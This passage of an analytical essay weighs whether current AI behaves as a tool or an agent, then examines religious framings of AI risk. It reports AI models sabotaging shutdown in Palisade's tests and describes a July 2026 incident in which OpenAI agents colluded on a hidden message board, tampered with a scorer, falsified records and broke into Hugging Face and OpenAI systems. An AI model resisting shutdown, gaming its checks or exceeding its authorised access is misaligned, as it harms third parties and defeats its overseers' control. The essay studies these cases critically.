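In the off-switch example, the system could raise its expected score from 0.9 to 1 by disabling the switch. Calling the system a companion would not change those numbers. Recasting AI as a partner changes people's attitudes, but it does not by itself answer the technical argument, which is about the machine's incentives.

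A relationship could still change the incentives if it included credible promises to the system. If the operator reliably let a stopped system finish later in 80 percent of cases, then with the same 10 percent chance of being stopped, the system's expected score with a working switch would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. It would then gain only 0.02 by tampering, instead of 0.1, so a small risk of getting caught could deter it. But this works only if the operator is willing to have the task done eventually. The operator should not make that promise if the task itself is harmful, which is when the switch matters most.

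The relational framing can also affect what people build. Pechawis's friends might refuse to build a system that serves only its owner, and Zhao would refuse to build one that can reflect on itself. If everyone refused, no such system could escape. But people who feel close to a system may be slower to suspect it or switch it off, and more willing to let it make decisions. More than half of the Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' study preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, which is risky if the AI's goals are wrong.

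A good relationship can still include safeguards. Lewis and colleagues quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who wanted people to make covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis". A covenant is worth little unless both sides will keep it, so people would need a way to check whether an AI would keep its side when nobody was watching. Confucian roles carry duties on both sides, and a loving parent still stops a child from running into the road. Confucius also taught that names should match reality, so a ruler deserves the title only if he acts like one. By that standard, an AI would have to show that it accepts correction before anyone called it a companion.

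## Does current AI behave like a tool or like an agent?

Researchers can test whether an AI accepts correction. A tool should do what its users ask, and when it goes wrong it should go wrong as other products do, by breaking down or doing the job badly. Three kinds of behaviour would suggest an agent instead:

1. The system pursues outcomes that its users did not ask for.
2. When something blocks it, it tries another way to reach the same outcome.
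3. It resists people who try to stop or change it.

Finding a way round obstacles, pursuing a goal nobody chose and failing to stop when ordered are not enough individually to make a system an agent. Satellite navigation finds a way round a closed road, but it is still a tool because the driver chose the destination. A lorry with failed brakes will not stop, but it has no destination of its own. A system that kept finding new routes to a place nobody had chosen, and ignored the driver's order to turn back, would be much harder to call a tool.

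### Two meanings of "agent"

The best-known behaviour-based account of agency comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something will do. Under the physical stance, people apply the laws of physics. Under the design stance, they assume that a thing will do what its maker intended, which is how most of us predict an alarm clock. Under the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and goals and work out what it would rationally do. Dennett thought that if this last method reliably predicts what a thing does, the thing really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover.

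Dennett's account doesn't make everything an agent, because the intentional stance has to predict things that simpler stances would miss. He joked that a lectern could count as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, but this tells us nothing new, since everyone already expects the lectern to stay put. If engineers can predict what the delivery system will do from a fault in its code, the design stance is enough. If they can predict it better by asking what would get the round finished, then on Dennett's account the system is an agent.

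Other philosophers require more of an agent than Dennett does. John Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, so it has beliefs only in an "as if" sense. Kant tied moral agency to freedom, the ability to recognise a duty and act on it. Successfully predicting a system's behaviour cannot show that it is conscious or free. The Vatican and the evangelical signatories of 2019 were using this more demanding sense when they denied that AI is a moral agent, while risk researchers usually mean something close to Dennett's.

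Dennett's standard suits safety work, because an engineer deciding where to put a barrier needs to know what the system will do next. But it is less reliable for language models than it looks, because they learned from human writing and may act out a scheming character in one conversation and a helpful one in the next. Describing a model by its goals is more convincing if the description holds across many different situations.

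### The debate over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why advanced AI had to be an agent. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the institute for neglecting the possibility that AI could be a tool instead. In the part that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he pointed out that Omohundro's definition of AI included goals.

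Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver. He thought a tool and an agent could both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as this kind of tool by default, and that it could even help them work out how to build safe agents.

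Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, he argued that tool AI would not be simple to build, and that it was not obvious that people should or would develop AGI that way. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that a driver can judge a suggested route, but someone who follows a huge plan they don't understand could unknowingly help an AI take over the world. Another reader imagined asking a tool for peace on earth, pressing Enter to approve its plan, and finding two years later that only crickets were left.

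These replies show that Karnofsky's design solves only part of the problem. A system with no stake in the outcome has no reason to deceive anyone. But it can still misunderstand what people want, and the more useful its plans are, the harder they will be for people to check.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out commercially to agents, because having a person approve each step slows a system down and a system that acts can learn from the results. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said that at work they would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

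In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers had modelled superintelligence on an idealised human decision maker. To keep the benefits of advanced AI without a single powerful agent, he proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a limited job, such as designing a chip or testing software. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could, although none of them would have broad goals of its own.

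The other proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and different co-authors set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not try to please people or bring about any outcome. It could also guard an agent by blocking any proposed action it judged too likely to cause harm. This partly meets Gwern's objection, because companies could keep their agents. But anyone with access to a Scientist AI could ask it which action would best achieve some goal and connect the answer to software that carries it out, so it would be safe only while its owners chose not to do this.

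The companies first built something close to what Karnofsky expected. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, answered questions on nearly any subject and waited for the next one. Developers later connected such models to software that runs code and uses websites, much as Gwern had predicted. The same model can therefore often be set up as either a tool or an agent. Drexler was right that companies would run many systems with limited jobs, but his proposal offers less safety if those systems work together without permission, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

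### What time horizons measure

People often cite METR's time horizons as evidence that AI is becoming more like an agent. METR bases them on how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A horizon of 16 hours means that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours, not that it works unsupervised for that long. In the 2025 paper that introduced the method, the horizon for 80 percent success was only about a fifth as long. Most of the tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, unlike much real work.

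Longer horizons show that models can keep working towards an outcome through many steps and setbacks, but METR assigned those outcomes, so the trend is not evidence that models set their own goals. A perfectly obedient system could have a horizon of a year. Someone who sees AI as a tool can accept the trend as evidence of better tools, while someone who fears agents can reply that a system with the wrong goal would now get much further before it failed. Horizon measurements can test claims about whether AI can sustain long projects, or soon will, but not whether a system will stay within its instructions.

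### Tests of shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, directly tested whether language models resist correction. It gave them simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in seven of 100 runs in which it had been explicitly told to allow it. Palisade later tested more models and reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that sabotage rates reached up to 97 percent in some conditions.

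Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions caused the resistance, because the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then clarified its own instructions and resistance fell, but a few models, including o3 and xAI's Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown.

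*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on scheming AI. It compares this research with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, when scientists based large claims on striking anecdotes. The paper calls for proper control conditions and more caution about describing models in terms of human motives.

On the tool reading, the models Palisade tested were software that resolved an ambiguous request badly. On the agent reading, they behaved as the off-switch example predicts for a system that gains only by finishing its task, which requires no survival instinct. DeepMind's result favours the tool reading and Palisade's later runs favour the agent reading, though not strongly, because only a few maths problems were at stake and the models are now old. If clear instructions ended the resistance in every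 model and every kind of task, it would be hard to argue that the models had a goal of their own. Ambiguity could not explain resistance that continued when a model had clear instructions and no unfinished task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provides much more evidence. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on separate tasks to test how well its models could break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public.

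Many of the agents had an impossible task. They had worked out how to produce the answer that was supposed to prove success, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. But OpenAI had not switched on any such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

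There is a strong case that human negligence caused the breach. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The company had switched off safeguards that it uses for customers. It later found that using the customer set-up in this kind of test could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Monitoring that it already ran elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

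Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's position is close to that of the owner in Exodus whose ox was known to gore, except that the warning had not reached everyone at OpenAI who needed it.

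Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity to attack Hugging Face, but not why they did so when nobody had asked them to. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR's later evidence counts against this. In a sample of the agents' written reasoning, METR found frequent acknowledgements that the behaviour was unintended, and no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

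The agents also kept trying when something blocked them. They worked on replacing the software they were supposed to break into, falsifying their own records and tampering with the scorer. When they gained a way into Hugging Face, hundreds switched to that route. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July while repairing the system behind it, and within about two days agents in a new round of tests had set up another. The second group had no memory of the first, which suggests that the model had a general tendency to look for such channels. This is more worrying than a single bad run because the tendency would return each time OpenAI started the model again.

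Whether the agents had goals of their own is less clear. OpenAI had given them the goal of passing the test, and the attack was a forbidden way to reach it. In that respect the case resembles the coin game, in which training rewarded something slightly different from what the trainers wanted. OpenAI says that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. But a few agents went beyond their own tasks and took steps that were likely to make them fail so that the others could learn from the result. In its reasoning, one agent that still had plenty of time left called giving up its own chance "rational".

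A defender of the tool reading can point out that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and that many did what the messages told them. One agent stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. That looks more like an obedient tool that cannot tell who its owner is than a determined schemer. I find this argument convincing for some of the followers, but it does not cover the agents that gave the orders, since no human had told them to do so.

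There is little evidence on whether the agents would resist correction. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, which would have given them no chance to resist. When Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, some noted that their access had expired and waited for it to return. Others spent the next six days breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. The agents that gave up their runs do not fit a simple survival drive, although instrumental convergence predicts only that an agent will preserve itself when doing so serves its goal.

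Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack in its written reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another kept exploring Hugging Face's machines but refrained from deleting or restarting them. Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. A theologian could say that the restrained agents' reasoning imitates a conscience they lack, but the rarity of restraint matters more for predicting behaviour.

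METR's findings have limits. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records to examine, most of them extremely long. The team gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so it may have made them seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

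### What would count against each side

Reading the attack as negligence is mostly about who should have prevented it, while reading it as goal pursuit is mostly about what the system will do next time. OpenAI accepts some of both readings, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The readings conflict only when someone claims that one of them is the whole explanation, for instance that better configuration would have been enough to prevent the attack.

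Similar attacks would seriously weaken that claim if they occurred when the tasks were solvable, the instructions were clear and all the usual safeguards were running. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken. If the new models do so but find another unauthorised way to succeed in a different situation, the fault is not in the configuration of one test.

The view that current AI behaves like an agent would lose much of its support if engineers traced the behaviour to one flaw in training, corrected the flaw, and found that the behaviour no longer appeared in unfamiliar settings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. The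 unfamiliar settings would need to look like ordinary work, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

Even a large improvement would not rule out another attack. Suppose that without safeguards, one agent in ten tries to break into other systems, and that with them, one in a thousand does. A company that runs 20,000 agents should still expect about 20 attempts. Even one could matter, since a single agent started the main message board in July.

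Better evidence may not bring the two sides together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk seldom disagreed about current facts, and more often disagreed about forecasts and cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the state of the technology but not on how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from failures. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts.

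Those who share LeCun's view that countermeasures always follow new threats could point out that Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they first ran code on its servers. A supporter of Yampolskiy's view could answer that OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until a week later.

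## Is belief in superintelligence a religion in secular form?

Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree mostly about forecasts, but some historians and scholars of religion think both sides' forecasts draw heavily on Christianity. In their view, people who no longer expect Christ to return have kept the rest of the story, in which the ordinary world suddenly gives way to paradise or ruin. The National Catholic Reporter reports that people in Silicon Valley use increasingly religious language about AI.

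Historians can investigate whether belief in superintelligence resembles or descends from religious belief. It is a question of logic whether that would be a reason to reject the belief, and critics often move from the historical question to the logical one without noticing.

### Noble's thousand-year history

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), disputed the common idea that religion and technology are at war. He called modern enthusiasm for technology "a continuation of a thousand-year-old Western tradition" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology*, 2011). His history starts with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who thought the mechanical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. It ends with space travel, genetic engineering and AI. He cites the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who ranked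 the arrival of AI with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life.

A reviewer for The New York Review of Books thought Noble mistook metaphors for beliefs. By Noble's method, NASA's choice of the names Mercury and Apollo would show that belief in the ancient gods still influenced its engineers. Noble admitted that most of the AI researchers he wrote about were agnostics or atheists, and that military and political pressures accounted for the huge spending on their field. Christian hopes also do little to explain the Soviet space programme.

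Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suggested in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* that Noble had cause and effect the wrong way round. Medieval Europeans were already using horse collars and more windmills before the first major religious defence of technology that Noble cites. Inventors presented their work as godly because their Christian society required it. If Barnes is right, religious talk about AI is better evidence of what persuades an audience than of why engineers build it.

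### Geraci's criteria and two books about AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower claim that is easier to check. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found three shared elements. By 2010 he had four:

1. The world divides into two opposed parts, one good and one bad.
2. People feel alienated because they are stuck in the bad part.
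3. A radically new world will end the division.
4. Its inhabitants will have purified bodies.

The ancient texts describe God defeating the evil that makes good people suffer, while the robotics books set mind against body and present technology as the means of rescue.

Geraci developed the criteria from books that promise salvation, such as Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). A harder test for these criteria is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10 percent chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

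| | *The Singularity Is Near* | *The Precipice* |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed parts | Minds are valuable and biological bodies hold them back | No such division |
| Alienation | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die | Ord values the present world and wants to protect it |
| A new world | Intelligence spreads through the whole universe | A long and good future is possible, but only if people avoid the catastrophe |
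| Purified bodies | Machine or virtual bodies for uploaded minds | The argument needs none |

Kurzweil's thinking fits the description of a secular religion well. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) notes that Kurzweil wrote openly of the need for a new religion and expects computers to recreate the dead. But Revelation promises justice as well as a better body, and Kurzweil's account has no persecutors and no last judgement. He also replaces God's plan with a supposed law of exponential growth, which anyone can compare with the data. Other writers in the same genre fit the description less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

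Ord hardly fits the comparison with religion, because he is less certain of catastrophe than prophets usually are. He does share with the ancient writers the idea of a decisive period in which everything is at stake and people must act. He warns that if AI surpasses us, we should expect to "cede our status as the most powerful species", but he thinks this catastrophe probably won't happen this century and gives it a 10 percent chance.

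A critic could reply that any belief in a decisive event with everything at stake is apocalyptic. Fear of nuclear war would then be apocalyptic too, however well founded. The New York Review of Books made this complaint about Noble's argument, which it called "virtually self-confirming".

Even some hopeful texts are a poor match for religion. In Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, patients keep their own bodies and have to wait for clinical trials.

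Geraci gives evidence that these ideas are influential but doesn't claim that they are false. In a survey he promoted on hobby websites, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts said they had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. A 2007 report from a committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity. When Kurzweil's Singularity University opened, more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places. Geraci thinks such ideas shape public funding "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". But he also found that many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, had never discussed Moravec's claims or Kurzweil's.

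### What believers say about themselves

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied believers directly. At a two-day transhumanist conference of about 60 people in Britain, she heard a speaker call for technology to end the suffering of all sentient beings. She told some participants that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, and they strongly denied it. She also followed LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. In a 2016 survey of its members, 84 percent of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views.

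Singler concluded that anxiety underlies both the hope at the conference and the despair she found online. That seems right, but it doesn't show that either is mistaken, since people are also anxious about real dangers. The denials also prove little, because someone can repeat a pattern learned in childhood without being aware of it.

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI research with waiting for the millennium, because its final goal always seems to lie in the future. The same is true of fusion power, so a better basis for comparison is whether there are partial results to check along the way. AI researchers said a program might one day beat the best human players at Go, and in 2016 one did. People awaiting the Second Coming have had no comparable partial success.

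The German scholar Oliver Krüger is more cautious: he acknowledges the movement's religious elements but does not classify it as a religion. In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), he traces the hope of living on in a machine to Christian theology, but also to Enlightenment ideas of progress and to theories of evolution. He also discusses "Promethean shame", the philosopher Günther Anders's term for the inferiority people feel beside machines that work better and last longer. This could explain Geraci's second criterion without theology, since someone who compares his memory with a hard disk can be dissatisfied with his brain even if he has never heard of the Fall.

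Whether any of this counts as religion depends partly on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By that standard transhumanism is clearly a religion, but a campaign for the rights of apes might be one too. If religion requires people to worship a god together, Levandowski's church, which barely had a congregation, is about the only candidate.

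### Is progress a Christian idea?

This argument is much older than the dispute about AI. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern faith in progress is Christian hope without God. He thought that the ancient Greeks mostly saw history as a cycle, that Jews and Christians gave it a direction and an end, and that later thinkers such as Hegel and Marx kept both but expected people to reach that end by themselves.

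One of Löwith's main examples was Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot from Calabria who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. In the third age, which he believed was close, people would receive spiritual knowledge directly. Some recent scholars find the same pattern in Kurzweil, who divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with intelligence filling the universe in the last. They assign the earliest epochs to the Father, the middle ones to the Son and the last ones to the Spirit.

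Kurzweil's six epochs do not fit neatly into Joachim's three ages, and almost any history with stages would fit about as well. To show that Kurzweil's scheme descends from Joachim's and doesn't just resemble it, a historian would need to trace how the idea reached Kurzweil. Noble tried to trace this path through Franciscan friars and Francis Bacon, but his reviewers doubted the later links.

Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for leaving Joachim out. Joachim linked the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist, and Ali argues that apocalyptic talk about AI still helps to preserve white dominance. His claim is about who benefits from such talk, so it could be true even if the danger were real.

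Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, answered Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that in Christian teaching God ends history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress expect the future to grow out of what they are already doing. He thought this expectation came largely from experience, as in astronomy, where each generation could improve on the observations of the last. He added that medieval Christians often feared the end of history and prayed for God to delay it, so their beliefs about the end were an unlikely source of optimism.

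But Blumenberg did think that Christianity had left Europeans with the question of what history as a whole was for. When Christianity's answer lost authority, people kept asking the question and stretched the modest idea of progress to answer it. He called this "reoccupation".

This distinction is useful for sorting claims about AI. A forecast that next year's models will complete longer tasks is about progress in the modest sense, and METR can test it. Kurzweil's belief that the universe is waking up is an answer to the old question about the purpose of history, and no graph of computing power could support it. Good's intelligence explosion is harder to classify because it would be a sudden break, like the Last Judgement, but would come from engineers' ordinary work.

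### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres propose a different ancestry in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which groups together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were early transhumanists who hoped to overcome all natural limits, and singularitarians try to bring about the singularity or make it go well. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, while longtermists give great weight to people who will live far in the future. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI grew out of these movements, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They think discriminatory attitudes survive in these movements.

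The seven movements share members, donors and ideas, and the early transhumanist Julian Huxley was a prominent eugenicist. But the label groups people who want opposite things. Some want to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, others want governments to ban it, and many effective altruists give their money to malaria charities. The movements' history therefore does not show what any particular member believes.

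Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that does not depend on history. An engineer can test a bridge or a medical scanner because its purpose is defined. Nobody can properly test a system meant to do anything, because nobody can list everything it might do, so Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. People who fear an AI takeover want something close to this, although Gebru and Torres regard much of the talk about "safe AGI" as a way for companies to avoid accountability.

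### Does the resemblance make the belief false?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and astronomer, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most of the doubters accepted the idea even though it still resembled Genesis.

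*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is unusually open in treating resemblance to religion as a reason for doubt. It argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble evangelical ones, which have always failed, and so deserve less trust than warnings from climate scientists. It cites an assessment of 17 climate models from past decades, all of which correctly predicted warming and ten of which got the amount about right. AI researchers have a worse record. In 1973 the Lighthill report found widespread disappointment in the field, and in 1992 Japan ended an $850 million AI project that had failed to live up to its publicity.

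This argument depends almost entirely on the track record of the predictions. If the climate models had failed, their lack of resemblance to Revelation would not have made them credible. The record of AI forecasts is also mixed. One reader replied that many recent ones had been too cautious, and the author agreed that this made the risk somewhat more credible. A religious longing for the end would explain why people predict it too early, but not why they are often surprised by how quickly it seems to approach.

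Critics also cite the many failed predictions of the world's end, as a writer does in the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse*. These failures are a good reason to distrust the methods those prophets used. But as the student essay points out, nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. The record would therefore contain only failed predictions whether the danger had been large or small.

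Critics would do better to ask whether people would have held the belief whatever the evidence. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then learn that many clever people are worried. If such worry is four times as likely when the danger is real, your estimate should rise to about 17 percent. If people raised on stories of the apocalypse would worry just as much whether or not the danger is real, their worry isn't evidence, and your estimate should stay at 5 percent rather than fall to zero. Discovering that a belief has an unreliable source removes a reason to hold it, but doesn't show that it is false.

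Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same point about flying saucers in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007). Cults that worship aliens would probably exist whether or not there were aliens, so the cults are not evidence that aliens don't exist.

Some of the people who warn about AI have clearly responded to evidence. Hinton said in 2023 that he had long thought machines smarter than people were decades away, and that recent language models had changed his mind. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, then came to believe that it would probably be disastrous. A sceptic might say that he only exchanged heaven for hell, but he gave up a hope that he had strong emotional reasons to keep.

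The critique works better against Kurzweil's larger claims, such as his prediction that the universe will wake up. It is much harder to say what observation in the next 20 years would disprove that than to check his prediction of human-level AI, which has a date.

People who doubt the danger have motives too, since it is comforting to believe that life will go on much as before, but those motives don't refute their view either.

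### The replies of the accused

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responds to the writer George Gilder's remark that his views are a substitute faith for people who have lost their religion. He admits there are similarities but says he was not looking for a new faith. He says he began studying trends in technology because, as an inventor, he wanted to know when his products would be practical. This is a believable account of why he graphed those trends, but it doesn't explain why he went on to predict the resurrection of the dead.

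The best reply is an argument that a reader can assess without knowing anything about the person who makes it. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers offered one in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as humans, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence, as far above us as we are above mice. In brief, his argument runs:

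1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon" he means within decades. One of his reasons for the first premise is that the brain is a kind of machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. The second and third premises rest on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Wars and a collective decision not to go ahead are among the things that might prevent this outcome.

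None of these premises refers to alienation, purified bodies or a new world. A critic has to say which premise is false, and could plausibly start with the doubts about Good's argument, which concern computers and minds and don't depend on Joachim of Fiore. Improvements might become harder to find, and if Müller is right about intelligence, "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning.

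The conclusion also leaves open whether a superintelligence would save people or kill them. Later in the same article, Chalmers considers whether a future AI could rebuild him from recordings and his writings. Geraci would immediately recognise the religious theme in that passage, but a reader can reject the idea and still accept the four-line argument.

### Pascal's wager with numbers

Critics also compare the case for worrying about AI to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that even people who doubt God's existence should live as believers. If God exists, they gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose only some worldly pleasures. Even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth more on average than a finite sacrifice.

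The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that it proves too much. Someone could invent a god who rewards only atheists, and that god would also have some tiny chance of existing. The wager gives no way to choose between that god and Pascal's, because an infinite reward makes every nonzero probability count the same.

To see whether the objection applies to AI, suppose that governments could spend $100 billion on a programme that would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. Count only the 8 billion people now alive:

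| Risk of extinction | Average number of lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.8 | $125 billion |
| 5 percent | 40 million | $2,500 |
| 20 percent | 160 million | $625 |

American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. By that standard, at a risk of one in a billion, the programme would be an absurd waste of money. Its supporters could justify it only by counting more lives. If they included the 10²³ people who, on Bostrom's cautious estimate, could live in our supercluster, the programme would save ten trillion lives on average, at a cost of one cent each. But people are right to distrust this reasoning, which is Pascal's, because the same multiplication would justify almost any project that someone claimed had a tiny chance of saving the future.

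Many researchers put the risk between 5 and 20 percent. At either figure, the programme would be well worth its cost, even counting only people already born. It would break even at a risk of about one in 80,000. No one considers it a Pascal's wager to insure a house against fire, which is less likely than Ord's 10 percent.

So anyone who calls the argument a Pascal's wager has to show that the risk is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk, but that doesn't show it is tiny, since an unknown probability may be large. Their doubt does count against the table, because if nobody knows how to reduce the risk by a tenth, the $100 billion might achieve nothing. It might even fund safety research that helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, a more realistic counterpart to the invented god who rewards atheists.

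### Roko's basilisk

One episode on LessWrong has the form of Pascal's wager. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. It could even simulate the dead to torment them. The threat was meant to make people help now. Because only those who had heard of the idea would be at risk, readers named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky, who hoped the idea was false, banned the topic, saying the post had caused some readers psychological harm.

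In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler treats the Roko's basilisk episode as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting that people regard as secular. The basilisk is an almighty judge with a hell, and people have a duty to serve it once they hear the message. The Last Word on Nothing compares it with the choices in Pascal's wager. Some forum members noticed the likeness, and a few said they had first heard the idea in Sunday school.

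The standard objection to Pascal's wager works just as well here. A different superintelligence might punish the people who *did* help, and Roko gave no good reason to expect his version instead. Once the machine existed, tormenting anyone would also waste computing power, because it could not change what they had done.

The basilisk shows that a mostly atheist community can come up with an idea much like hell, but it is weak evidence about the community's other beliefs. Unlike the basilisk, the system in the off-switch example punishes nobody and does not depend on anyone believing in it.

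## How framings affect what the public thinks about AI risk

Voters' beliefs about AI affect which laws pass, and users' beliefs affect how many decisions they hand to AI. Researchers have used several methods to study how framings influence these beliefs. Studying stories, forum posts and metaphors can show which descriptions of AI are in circulation, but not whether they change anyone's opinion. Surveys can show whether religious people worry more or less than others, but not whether religion is the reason. Experiments can show that a description changed people's answers, because participants are randomly assigned to read different descriptions. But most experimenters ask their questions only minutes later, so their results don't show whether the change lasts.

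### Stories and metaphors

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, sorted the themes of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live far longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear that nobody will need them. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will lose interest in one another. They hope for power over their enemies, but fear that the machines will turn on them. In each pair, a machine able to fulfil the hope could also bring about the fear. The collection reflects what writers find interesting, though, and few of them would choose to write about ordinary, reliable software.

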